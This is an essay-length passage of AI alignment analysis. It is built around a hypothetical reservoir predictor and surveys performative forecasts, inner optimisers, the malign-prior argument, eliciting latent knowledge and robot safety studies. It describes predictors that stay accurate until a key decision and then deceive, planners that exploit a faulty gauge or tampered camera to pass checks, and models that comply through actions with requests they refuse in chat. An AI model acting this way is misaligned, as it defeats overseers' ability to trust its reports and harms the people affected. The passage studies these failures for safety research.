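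A forecast that comes true may still be a bad one to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that it is always possible to efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict calibration tests, but that these predictions are not always desirable. In the valley, a forecast of 30% is perfectly accurate, but publishing it empties the reservoir. King and Mertens (2023), who study self-fulfilling predictions made by machines, observe that true predictions are difficult to fault. A predictor's long record of accuracy could therefore hide the harm its forecasts cause.

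### When training rewards a self-fulfilling forecast

A predictor that publishes a 30% chance of drought has not necessarily been trained to favour a drought. That depends on where the outcomes come from and how the training procedure uses them.

If developers train a predictor only on old records, its outputs cannot change the outcomes in that data, so the training loss rewards it only for matching what happened. The predictor may later make a self-fulfilling forecast, but training did not reward it for doing so.

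Now suppose the developers retrain it each year on the outcomes that followed its published forecasts. Ordinary gradient training treats each outcome as a fixed number and moves the next forecast towards it. A forecast of 60% leads to a level of 80%, so the next forecast is higher, while a forecast of 40% leads to a level of 30%, so the next is lower. The predictor settles on the self-consistent forecast on the side of 50% where it started, and it needs no preference between outcomes to do so. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a similar process in which operators keep asking a predictor the same question, with its previous answers among the inputs, until the answer stops changing.

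Selecting predictors by their accuracy after publication, by contrast, can favor one that causes shortages. Suppose the level ends up within a few points of 30% every year when the farmers have emptied the reservoir, but varies widely around 80%, depending on the summer's rain, when they have not. The mean squared error might be 4 for a predictor that always publishes 30% and 100 for one that always publishes 80%. A company that tries both in similar valleys and keeps the more accurate one will keep the one that causes shortages. Reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward would also push a predictor toward publishing 30%.

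The system's behaviour now favours empty reservoirs because they are easier to predict, and favouring them counts as a value under the definition used here. Nobody wrote an objective that favours them. This value came from how the developers scored the predictor, without any planner.

Consequence invariance forbids this kind of selection. Under Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor treats its own published answer as an intervention and estimates what would follow from each possible answer. A published forecast q should satisfy

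q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability for y given the information x, and "do" means that the system actually publishes q. When several answers satisfy the equation, separate code chooses among them by a written rule, such as preferring the answer with the lower probability of harm. If none does, the code can publish the answer that comes closest. For the valley, engineers could tell the code to prefer more water, which puts the preference where anyone can read it.

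This rule is easier to apply to developers than to customers. If every valley buys forecasts from the company with the best record, the market selects predictors by how accurate their forecasts prove after publication, even if no company selects for this in training. Bengio and colleagues also let a later version of the predictor train on the outcomes of earlier answers, treating them as ordinary observations. The later version could learn that drought forecasts have preceded droughts, which is true and useful, without being rewarded for having caused the droughts.

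A stricter remedy is to seal a random sample of the predictor's forecasts until the outcomes are known, and to score only those in training. Publishing 30% in the valley would then not raise the predictor's score, because the farmers cannot respond to a sealed forecast. Such a system is called a counterfactual oracle because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

The method has three drawbacks. A company that forecasts the August level of 100 reservoirs and seals one forecast in fifty gets only two usable results a year. Sealing a flood forecast could also leave a village without a warning. Finally, readers have to remember that a forecast of 3.4 metres is correct if the river would have reached that height without the forecast, even if the operator opens the gate and the river only reaches 2.6 metres. Records from before the predictor existed avoid the first two problems,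 but they become less useful as the valley changes.

### A search process inside the predictor

Training can reward a low loss without determining how the network achieves it. One way to predict a person who plans is to work through her options much as she would, so a network might learn to search through options itself. Researchers call such a process an inner optimiser. An inner optimiser would be dangerous if it searched for something other than accurate predictions, such as answers that keep people relying on the network, and training did not reveal the difference.

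The clearest evidence of learned search outside language models comes from games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual external search. In positions with a clear best line of play, they could often predict from the network's internal activity the move it would favour two turns later. The network had therefore learned to look ahead while processing a single position.

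This is weaker evidence about weather predictors. A chess network of this kind learns to predict the moves that a search procedure rates highest, and both players in its data are trying to win, so looking ahead helps it directly, whereas air has no goals. Researchers have not described any feature in GraphCast or in river networks that searches over actions, although they were not looking for one. Such a search would be more useful to a river predictor trained on gate positions, because people chose those positions.

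Bengio and colleagues try to show that a dangerous inner optimiser is unlikely even in a very capable predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. They group predictors into bands of similar training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks' weights are random, and C is the most that training can multiply that fraction. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most

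C × R.

If one random predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common, at most one trained predictor in a million would be dangerous.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

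If the predictor contains an inner optimiser, its errors are not independent, because a single internal goal could produce all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative, but without independence there is no comparable estimate of R.

They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. An inner optimiser might still become common because search helps with prediction, and its target might be wrong by accident. They acknowledge such accidental correlations and propose tests for them, such as training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

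They also give a simpler result for readers who doubt the bound. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the correct Bayesian probabilities, so training would have removed any inner optimiser that distorted its answers. This result still assumes that the correct probabilities are safe to use with the guardrail, which another argument gives reason to doubt.

### The malign prior argument

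A Bayesian predictor needs a prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. The most general choice is the Solomonoff prior, which considers every possible computer program and favours short ones:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p in bits),

where the sum runs over all programs p that print the data x. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits longer counts about a thousand times less.

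In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes.
2. Intelligent agents with preferences evolve in some of those universes.
3. These agents work out that predictors in other universes take their program seriously, and that they can affect those predictors by controlling its output.
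4. They output correct predictions until an important decision depends on them, then output whatever leads to the decision they want.

Xu gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a simple set of rules by which cells on a grid live or die. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and instructions for reading the output could take as few as 16 bytes. An honest program for the village gauge has to describe the laws of our universe and then pick out that gauge from everything in it, which could take many more bytes. The program that simulates the agents does not need to contain the gauge's location, because the agents can work out which predictions matter and concentrate on those.

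That concentration gives the agents an advantage. Xu guesses that they might care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and about one decision in a thousand. By giving up accuracy everywhere else, they could gain a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹² where they want influence, which would offset a program 30 to 40 bits longer than an honest predictor.

Xu argues that a program which behaves well and later turns malign need not be longer than one which just behaves well, because the agents inside it decide on that strategy themselves and nobody has to write the later behaviour into the program.

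A stronger objection is that evidence should remove the influence of such programs. Suppose a malign program starts with a ten-bit advantage over an honest one, and each time it deviates, it assigns the actual observation half the probability the honest program does. Each deviation reduces the advantage by one bit, so ten deviations cancel it. One participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 essay by Cole Wyeth, points out that similar guarantees hold for versions with limits on program length and running time. But the agents could wait for a single decision that cannot be undone. Daily gauge readings would correct a predictor that gave deliberately false forecasts of ordinary floods, but the correction would come too late if its only false forecast was about whether the dam would hold.

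The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that agents inside a program could understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computing power than the predictor does. A commenter on the essay agreed that a malign program has to be more efficient than the predictor that considers it, but said that algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency. Even so, a predictor that contained agents much cleverer than itself would be using its computing power poorly, and its developers would have reason to fix that whether or not the agents were malign.

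Writers disagree about how much of this applies to machines that people can build. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) shows that an attempt to make a universal predictor meet two plausible requirements of computability fails, and he questions its value as an ideal for machine learning. Wyeth thinks the argument gains some credibility because the Solomonoff prior includes no assumption of "running on a computer", but he still has many reservations. But David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the conclusion does not depend much on Solomonoff induction.

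A river network is too small to contain civilisations, and its training does not involve comparing all possible programs. The argument is more relevant to Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues propose a prior over descriptions of the world in language, mathematics and code, which can be any length but are favoured if they are short. They reply that the ideal predictor could consider hypotheses about malicious agents without becoming a malicious agent. If such a hypothesis became likely, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain its answers. The predictor would also predict harm from the agents, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

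This reply works if the hypothesis openly predicts the harm. In Xu's scenario, however, the simulated agents choose what their program predicts, so they could make it predict a low probability of harm. The theorem would not reveal this, because its measure of danger uses the ideal predictor's own probabilities. Whether those probabilities reflect the relevant hazards is a separate question that, according to Bengio and colleagues, their theorems do not settle.

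Developers could also penalise programs that take a long time to run, which would discourage simulations of a universe. But the same penalty would discourage accurate physics that needs a lot of computation, such as a detailed simulation of water breaking through an embankment.

### From answers to actions

A more immediate problem is that people may not limit a predictor to answering questions. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building agents. An operator who has to read forecasts during the night might well prefer a machine that moves the gates for her.

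Adding the planner described earlier is nearly enough to turn the reservoir predictor into such a machine. A person who asked the predictor about a thousand gate schedules and followed the best one would be doing the same search by hand. "Only answers questions" therefore describes how people use a predictor, and nothing in the predictor can stop them from using it differently.

Bengio and colleagues accept that useful systems will sometimes need to act. They would handle database searches, experiments and tool use in separate code that people can inspect, and leave the predictor's training unchanged. Their safety argument would not cover a predictor trained on the results of its own actions.

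They also reply that a predictor can be valuable because other people build agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the estimate was too high. LawZero presents this as one of its main uses. Unlike a guardrail cost inside a planner, this check could be applied to an agent that somebody else had trained.

An action can pass the check and still contribute to a disaster. Suppose α = 1 and an agent takes ten actions that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.5. The guardrail allows all ten. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which takes the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a fixed risk budget for the whole series of actions, but they leave the details to future work.

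An agent that searches thousands of plans for one the guardrail will accept may also find one whose harm the guardrail happens to underestimate, even if its predictor is entirely honest. Byrnes raised the same objection to judges trained on human feedback. The theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns how often training produces a dangerous predictor. LawZero also excludes honest mistakes and the safety of larger agentic systems from its claims, and is now working on agentic extensions of the design.

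Scientist AI could estimate the probability that people will drown because it has learned about drowning from text. A guardrail built on the reservoir predictor would have only water levels and gate positions, so its engineers would have to define H as a water level at a gauge. They could leave the campers out of that definition as easily as out of an objective.

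## The view that human values can be found inside the predictor's model of the world

The campers are still at risk because nobody has written them into the reservoir system. Some researchers hope that engineers will not have to write everything in. These researchers expect that a good enough predictor of a world with people in it will form concepts of people and their welfare, and that engineers could attach an objective to those concepts.

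A predictor that sees only water levels and gate positions has little reason to form such concepts. Suppose it also receives quarter-hourly records of the village's electricity and mains water use, and has to forecast both. These records have no author either, but forecasting them means inferring when people get up, go on holiday or leave home ahead of a flood. The predictor would need a latent variable for whether people are at home, but it is less clear that it would need one for whether they are well.

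According to *Convergence of abstractions*, a statement of research plans, if a world model contained a variable that represented human values accurately enough, engineers could build a fairly simple optimiser around the model and point the optimiser at that variable. The statement calls this far from sufficient for a safe superintelligence, though possibly a key stage in a longer programme.

### Natural abstractions

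The main theoretical argument comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a forest in *Alignment By Default* (2020). The model would predict everything the trees do, but none of its variables would stand for a tree. To find the trees, somebody would have to specify which patterns of molecules count as trees. Likewise, a molecular simulation of people would predict whatever their values lead them to do, without containing a representation of those values that an engineer could use as an objective.

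Yet trained neural networks often do have a simple internal representation of trees, such as one neuron or one direction in their activity. Wentworth's explanation is that real networks cannot afford to track molecules. Most details of a tree make no difference to anything far away, because noise wipes them out. A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps the information about a thing that matters at a distance and drops the rest. If X is the detailed state of the thing, Y is something far away and f(X) is the summary, then

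P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

For a gauge 20 kilometres below the reservoir, X could be the position and speed of every drop leaving the dam, and f(X) the flow in cubic metres per second. Two releases with different eddies and the same flow produce the same level at the gauge, so a predictor with limited memory does best by tracking the flow. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world largely determines which summaries are efficient, so people and neural networks should arrive at many of the same concepts.

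Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree". Humans have values much as trees have branching patterns, so a network that summarises humans should hold information about their values in some separable part. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values. He later said the figure referred to the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction. In the reservoir's objective, the predictor might then supply H, the flooded houses, but somebody would still have to choose w.

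### Alignment by default

A predictor can represent human values without anything acting on them. In Wentworth's scenario, developers train a predictor, then give a second learner access to the predictor's internal activity and train it on people's judgements of what is good. The judgements are imperfect, but the predictor already contains a simple representation of human values, so the second learner can score well just by using it. Wentworth describes this as using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy of human values".

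This works only if the judgements are good enough that human values explain them well, but poor enough that the learner cannot work out how the judges actually reached them. If it could, it would do better by modelling the judges, mistakes included. Wentworth says that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and that most of the objectives people use in training would not meet them both.

He hopes developers could find a suitable objective by trying many and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. This selects for systems that look right, but some may not be, and nothing in the scenario would reveal which. He puts the chance of success at 10–20% if the predictor has a simple representation of human values. Multiplying by his original 70% gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

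Wentworth still finds the scenario attractive because a success would be unusually good. The system would pursue a basically correct model of human values, and it could help design its successors without passing on a distorted version. His odds are for systems with broad predictive power over the real world. They should be lower for a predictor of river levels and electricity use, which covers much less of the world.

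### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that the hard part of aiming an AI at human values is specifying what those values refer to. People's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, not on what they see. A woman who wants strangers to be happy wants this even if she never meets them, and would not be satisfied if they only looked happy. But engineers compute an AI's objective from measurements.

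The villagers want the village to be dry, while the planner's objective penalises readings above 3 metres on the village gauge. Suppose the gauge stands in a chamber connected to the river by a narrow pipe. When the river gate opens suddenly after a dry spell, the first surge carries mud into the pipe, and the gauge stays at 2.1 metres for several hours whatever the river does. This has happened a few times, so the predictor has learned it. As before, let the score be the number of hectares of crops flooded plus λ for each metre by which the reading exceeds the bank.

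| Schedule | Predicted reading | Real level | Crops flooded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the river gate slowly and send some water down the channel | 2.9 m | 2.9 m | 80 ha | 80 |
| Open the river gate suddenly and send all the water down the river | 2.1 m | 3.6 m | 0 ha | 0 |

The planner chooses the sudden opening and floods the village. Raising λ does not help, because the reading never goes above 3 metres. A better predictor would not help either, since the forecast of the reading is already correct.

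The predictor probably contains the missing information. Gauges further downstream will rise, and the village gauge will jump when the pipe clears. To forecast these readings, the predictor needs some internal record of the real water level and the blockage. If engineers could find that record and compute the penalty from it, the planner would reject the sudden opening.

Some concepts that people care about have no such counterpart. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopted her model of the world would make false predictions, and what she cares about would be undefined in a more accurate model. "The village is dry" is much easier to translate because it depends only on the depth of water at each house. Welfare lies somewhere between the two, and nobody can yet write down what it depends on.

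Asking people to judge outcomes does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in the news, but overlook killings that the pictures do not show. The AI concludes that people want mass killings to go unreported.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to train a predictor to report what it represents about events its sensors do not show. Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. The predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and outputs the footage the camera would record. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to reproduce their ratings, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted footage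 that model rates highest.

Many of the possible sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage would look perfect and get the top rating. But to predict that footage, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere.

Christiano and his coauthors therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Trainers can check the answers only in scenes they understand, so they let a weak AI run the vault, where any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on human answers about those scenes. They hope it will also answer correctly about scenes they could not have judged.

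At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator can look up where the diamond is and check whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. The two give the same answers in every training scene, so they have the same training loss, and it is not obvious which one training would produce. They differ only when the planner finds a form of tampering that people cannot see, in which case the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

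Trainers' mistakes can make things worse by favouring a human simulator over a direct translator. Suppose the reservoir's engineers label 500 past storms "dry" or "flooded" from the gauge readings. In five of the storms, mud had blocked the pipe and the village flooded, but the engineers wrote "dry". A direct translator matches 495 of the labels, while a human simulator matches all 500. If the five mistakes had been random, neither reporter would have matched those labels. Wentworth's scenario therefore needs people whose errors have no pattern that a learner could pick up, and engineers who trust a faulty gauge don't meet that requirement because their errors follow the gauge's.

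More sensors would help, and a second gauge is cheap. The planner can move only two gates, so it would have trouble keeping both readings low during a flood. Christiano and his coauthors agree that adding sensors is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it when a powerful AI is searching for plans that look good. In their example, an AI guards a diamond, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from that AI.

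The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, to make training more likely to produce the direct translator. The human simulator gives the same answer about any two scenes that look alike, while the translator's answer depends on what is really happening. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. If people believe that 2% of low readings hide a flood, this reporter would answer "flooded" for 2% of low readings, regardless of whether the village really floods.

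The researchers are looking for a training method for which they cannot think of any counterexample. This standard is demanding, and a method could fail it and still work on the networks people actually build. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Engineers could test such a map for the blocked gauge by walking down to the river, but they have no comparable test for a map from electricity use to welfare.

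### Reading the world model directly

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, would rather decode the model than train it to report. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), he argues that people could align an AI if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and goals remained obscure. He describes three ways to proceed:

1. Fine-tune the existing AI so that it aims at the right concept in its world model instead of at something that merely correlates with it.
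2. Discard everything except the world model, and train a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) to pursue that concept.
3. Write a general search procedure by hand and run it on the world model.

The second way avoids any goals the original AI had already formed. It suits a predictor of physical data particularly well, because there is little to discard. Engineers would find the predictor's variable for the real water level and train a gate controller on it.

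Ruthenis expects world models to be readable because many parts of an AI have to use them. A planner may need any fact at any time, so the facts should be stored in a consistent format, and people who worked out that format could read the whole model. He admits the evidence from current systems is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave the new location when asked about the tower but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. He suspects that only more capable AIs need a unified world model.

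He is also unsure what to look for. People may be too inconsistent for "human values" to refer to anything definite, so he suggests other targets: the process of moral philosophy by which people try to work out their values, corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction), and the intended meaning of an instruction. These all concern people who reason, argue or give orders, so a predictor trained on rivers and electricity meters is even less likely to represent them than to represent welfare.

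One commenter on the essay objected that a model can divide the same world into parts in many ways, and that training affects which division it learns. Finding good goals would then require controlling how the model learns, as well as having a method for reading it afterwards. Another commenter was very optimistic about finding concepts such as chairs but very pessimistic about finding human values.

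By September 2025, Ruthenis had changed both the method and the aim. His *Research Agenda* proposes building a world model that people can read from the start, by searching for the shortest program, in a language such as Python, that describes a large body of data. If a hundred gauges rise after the same storm, a program that describes the storm once is shorter than one that describes each rise separately. The shortest program should therefore contain a variable for the storm, defined simply enough for a person to follow.

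Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. He considers the theory of how to learn an abstraction from many samples well developed. He has a conceptual picture, but no formal account, of how to recognise a familiar abstraction in a new place, and only preliminary ideas about how to sort raw data into suitable samples. He thinks finishing in three to five years is possible and in under ten is realistic.

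The finished model would have no goals. People would consult it for knowledge, for example about how to align an AI. This proposal is close to the view that a predictor should only answer questions. Ruthenis's reason for it is that researchers do not seem on track to solve the full alignment problem in time.

### What a model of planetary orbits learned

So far, the concepts researchers have found in predictors of physical data are close to the quantities they forecast. The concepts of soil moisture in river-forecasting networks and cyclones in GraphCast fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, though GraphCast's grid feature does not. Planetary orbits allow a stricter test, because physicists know the exact law that produces the data.

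In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network of 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends on its state, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test whether the network used this state, the researchers devised an "inductive bias probe." They made 100 small datasets, each pairing orbits with a different simple function of the state, and fine-tuned the network on each. In every new task, a network that relied on the state should give similar answers for two orbits in nearly the same state. This one often gave different answers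 for such orbits, and gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. The five formulas were all different and all nonsensical, and three did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true state.

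An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

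The same could happen with people. A house that uses no electricity might belong to a family on holiday or to one that cannot pay the bill. Distinguishing the two houses improves a predictor's accuracy only if their later readings differ, for instance because the holiday ends after two weeks. Even then, the predictor would have learned about holidays and unpaid bills, and only indirectly about hardship.

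### Kepler and Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that in the trained network, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only 0.86, and a network that represents distance this poorly can hardly compute gravity from it.

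They trained new networks on simpler data, a single planet on an ellipse around a fixed sun, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and searched its internal activity for the force on the planet and the dimensions of its ellipse. The table gives the R² of the best linear estimates.

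| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network could see many past positions, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. It represented the force, as Newton would, when it could see only two. Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines each position from the two before it.

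This result partly supports Wentworth. Each network arrived at a concept that human astronomers had also found, without being given it. But the length of a network's memory, not the planets, determined which concept it learned, much as the commenter on Ruthenis's essay had warned. The networks with long memories also predicted more accurately, so a developer who selected for accuracy would get a network that had learned ellipses rather than forces.

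That choice would matter to a planner, which needs to predict what happens when it intervenes. An ellipse describes only the orbit of an undisturbed planet. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model of the underlying mechanism would stay reliable far outside its training data, but they have not tested this.

The long-memory network predicted orbits from ellipses, yet a linear estimate of force from its activity still fitted fairly well, with a value of about 0.9, presumably because force varies with the planet's position on its ellipse. An estimate of the villagers' welfare might fit just as well but actually measure how warm their houses are. A planner that used this estimate would heat the houses regardless of the villagers' other problems.

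Liu and colleagues could tell 0.9 from 0.999 because they could calculate the true force at every moment. They point out that such a search works only when people know beforehand what to look for. The hydrologists who found soil moisture in a river network also had independent estimates of soil moisture for comparison. Wentworth acknowledges that researchers do not know what kind of mathematical object a representation of human values would be, and might not recognise one if they saw it. Gauges and meters provide no record of welfare to check such a representation against. The closest thing to such a record is what the villagers say about their own lives, which engineers would have to bring in from outside the predictor's data.

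## The view that a character can be added back

A language model has learned from many people's writing about their homes, fears and obligations. If a river predictor lacks that knowledge, engineers can join the two. The "Altruism Controller" paper proposes this for agents of LeCun's kind. On this view, the finished system can have characters even though the predictor has none.

Engineers could put a language model in front of the predictor and let it request forecasts. They could also train a single network on text and physical data together, or write a character into the training data. These arrangements differ a good deal in what the character gets to decide.

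### A language model that asks for forecasts

Suppose the operator talks to a chat model that can send a gate schedule to the reservoir predictor and get back the forecast water levels. The Assistant decides which schedules to try, works out what the forecasts mean for people and chooses what to recommend. If the chat model can also move the gates, the Assistant decides what happens to the valley. Nobody has to write down w, because the Assistant's view of what a house is worth comes from human writing and post-training.

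This arrangement could supply what a written objective leaves out. The verifier approved a schedule that kept the forecast at or below 2.8 metres, although the campsite floods at 2.5. An Assistant knows from text that people camp beside rivers in summer. It could ask the operator whether anyone is there tonight, then look for a schedule that stays under 2.5 metres.

The Assistant sees only what the predictor returns. If mud has blocked the village gauge and the tool reports only the predicted reading, the Assistant receives 2.1 metres when the river is at 3.6. It might think to ask about the gauges downstream, but if it doesn't, its good character won't protect the village from flooding.

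The Assistant may also behave differently when it acts than when it talks. In the closest experiments, chat models controlled a robot arm. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave five instructions to seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the instructions would be dangerous to carry out, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models had no extra training on robots, and only the form of their output changed.

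| What the model had to produce | Requests refused in text or simulation |
|---|---|
| Instructions for a user | 73% |
| Its own plan, as the controller of a robot | 84% |
| Computer code that calls pick-and-place functions | 25% |
| Gripper positions, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper positions, from images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

Writing code that calls functions is the closest of these to calling a river predictor. The models refused 84% of the time when they planned from a list of the objects but 18% when they moved the arm with the same list, so poor visual perception can't explain the whole drop. In 612 trials with gripper control on a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the physical robot.

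The transcripts suggest several causes. In some runs the model failed to recognise an object, and in others it named the object but did not work out what would happen. In 174 physical runs where models went ahead with the can, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raise these dangers in text.

Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task, and a language model labelled the simulated trials. One task was to stab a doll, which hurts nobody, so refusing is not obviously right. A reservoir front end would also work mostly with words and numbers, like the models that wrote plans. Engineers might therefore make the Assistant explain its plan in words before it gets access to the gates. Sun and colleagues did not test whether that would restore the refusals.

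A language model can also do the smaller job of checking a controller that somebody else built. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to check a robot controller's actions. The model could allow an action or make the arm hold still. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of hazards to people, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away somebody's valuables. Averaged over all categories, it caught 77% of hazards and raised false alarms on 10% of safe tasks. The property result is discouraging for controlling a reservoir, where the choice is between flooding houses and flooding crops.

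### One network for words and movements

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs robot movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, developers usually train a network on images and text first. They then fine-tune it to reproduce the actions in recorded robot demonstrations, many of them made by people steering the robot. Some also train it on people's preferences, though collecting feedback from physical robots is expensive. Whereas V-JEPA 2-AC used such recordings to learn what each movement does, these models learn which movement to make, so they are imitators in Byrnes's sense.

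Proponents of this view hope that characters learned from text will influence the movements. If the network writes a plan in words before it acts, a character can shape that plan. But the network learns the movements themselves from recordings that may never include the operators' reasons, and a network that outputs only movements has no written plan for a character to shape.

The sum over characters shows that choosing a good character helps only where the network has learned that good and bad characters act differently, so joint training has to teach it that difference for physical decisions. Suppose a network gives a careful helper and a saboteur equal probability, and has learned from text that the helper would advise warning the village 99% of the time and the saboteur 20%. Raising the helper's probability from 0.50 to 0.99 raises the probability of that advice from about 60% to 98%.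 But suppose the network's data reveal almost nothing about how either character would set a gate, so it predicts that the helper would open the channel gate 52% of the time and the saboteur 48%. The same change in character then raises the probability of opening the gate only from 50% to 52%.

Changing the form of a model's output can make it refuse less often, even without robot training. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests on one test when it answered in words, but only 9.7% when it had to answer by marking a location in the image. Further safety training raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%, so developers can largely close this gap. Harm to property remained a weak point, as it was for the judge in *HazardArena*. The retrained model refused to locate targets in 97.2% of cases involving harm to people, but in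 only 64.0% of cases involving harm to property.

Training on robot actions also raises the question of whether the network still represents harm at all. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested two models that output only movements and so cannot refuse in words. They gave each task either a harmless or a harmful reason. The model π0.5 completed 97.1% of tasks with a harmless reason and between 95% and 97% with a harmful one. The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed every task with either kind of reason because it couldn't cope with the extra sentence, so its failure to complete harmful requests was not a sign of safety.

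The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect harmful intent from the networks' internal activity. In the base language and vision-language models, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After robot training, their scores fell by up to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The information may have survived in a form that these classifiers can't detect. Both robot models had been fine-tuned on one narrow set of tasks, so the loss may not be typical. The comparison was with base models, so it measures what happens to knowledge about harm, which is only part of what makes an Assistant refuse.

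Chen and colleagues built pairs of tasks that require nearly the same motion, one safe and one unsafe, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the models became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. On a physical arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby, the model π0 completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of unsafe ones. The researchers suspect that training on actions suppresses or bypasses the network's information about danger.

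They then mixed in an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm approached the objects and withdrew. Completion of unsafe tasks on the physical arm fell to 0.4%, and completion of safe tasks stayed at 47.4%. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that looked or sounded alike. The robot had learned when to withdraw its arm partly from surface features, so the result is closer to a learned guardrail than to a character whose good conduct extends to new situations.

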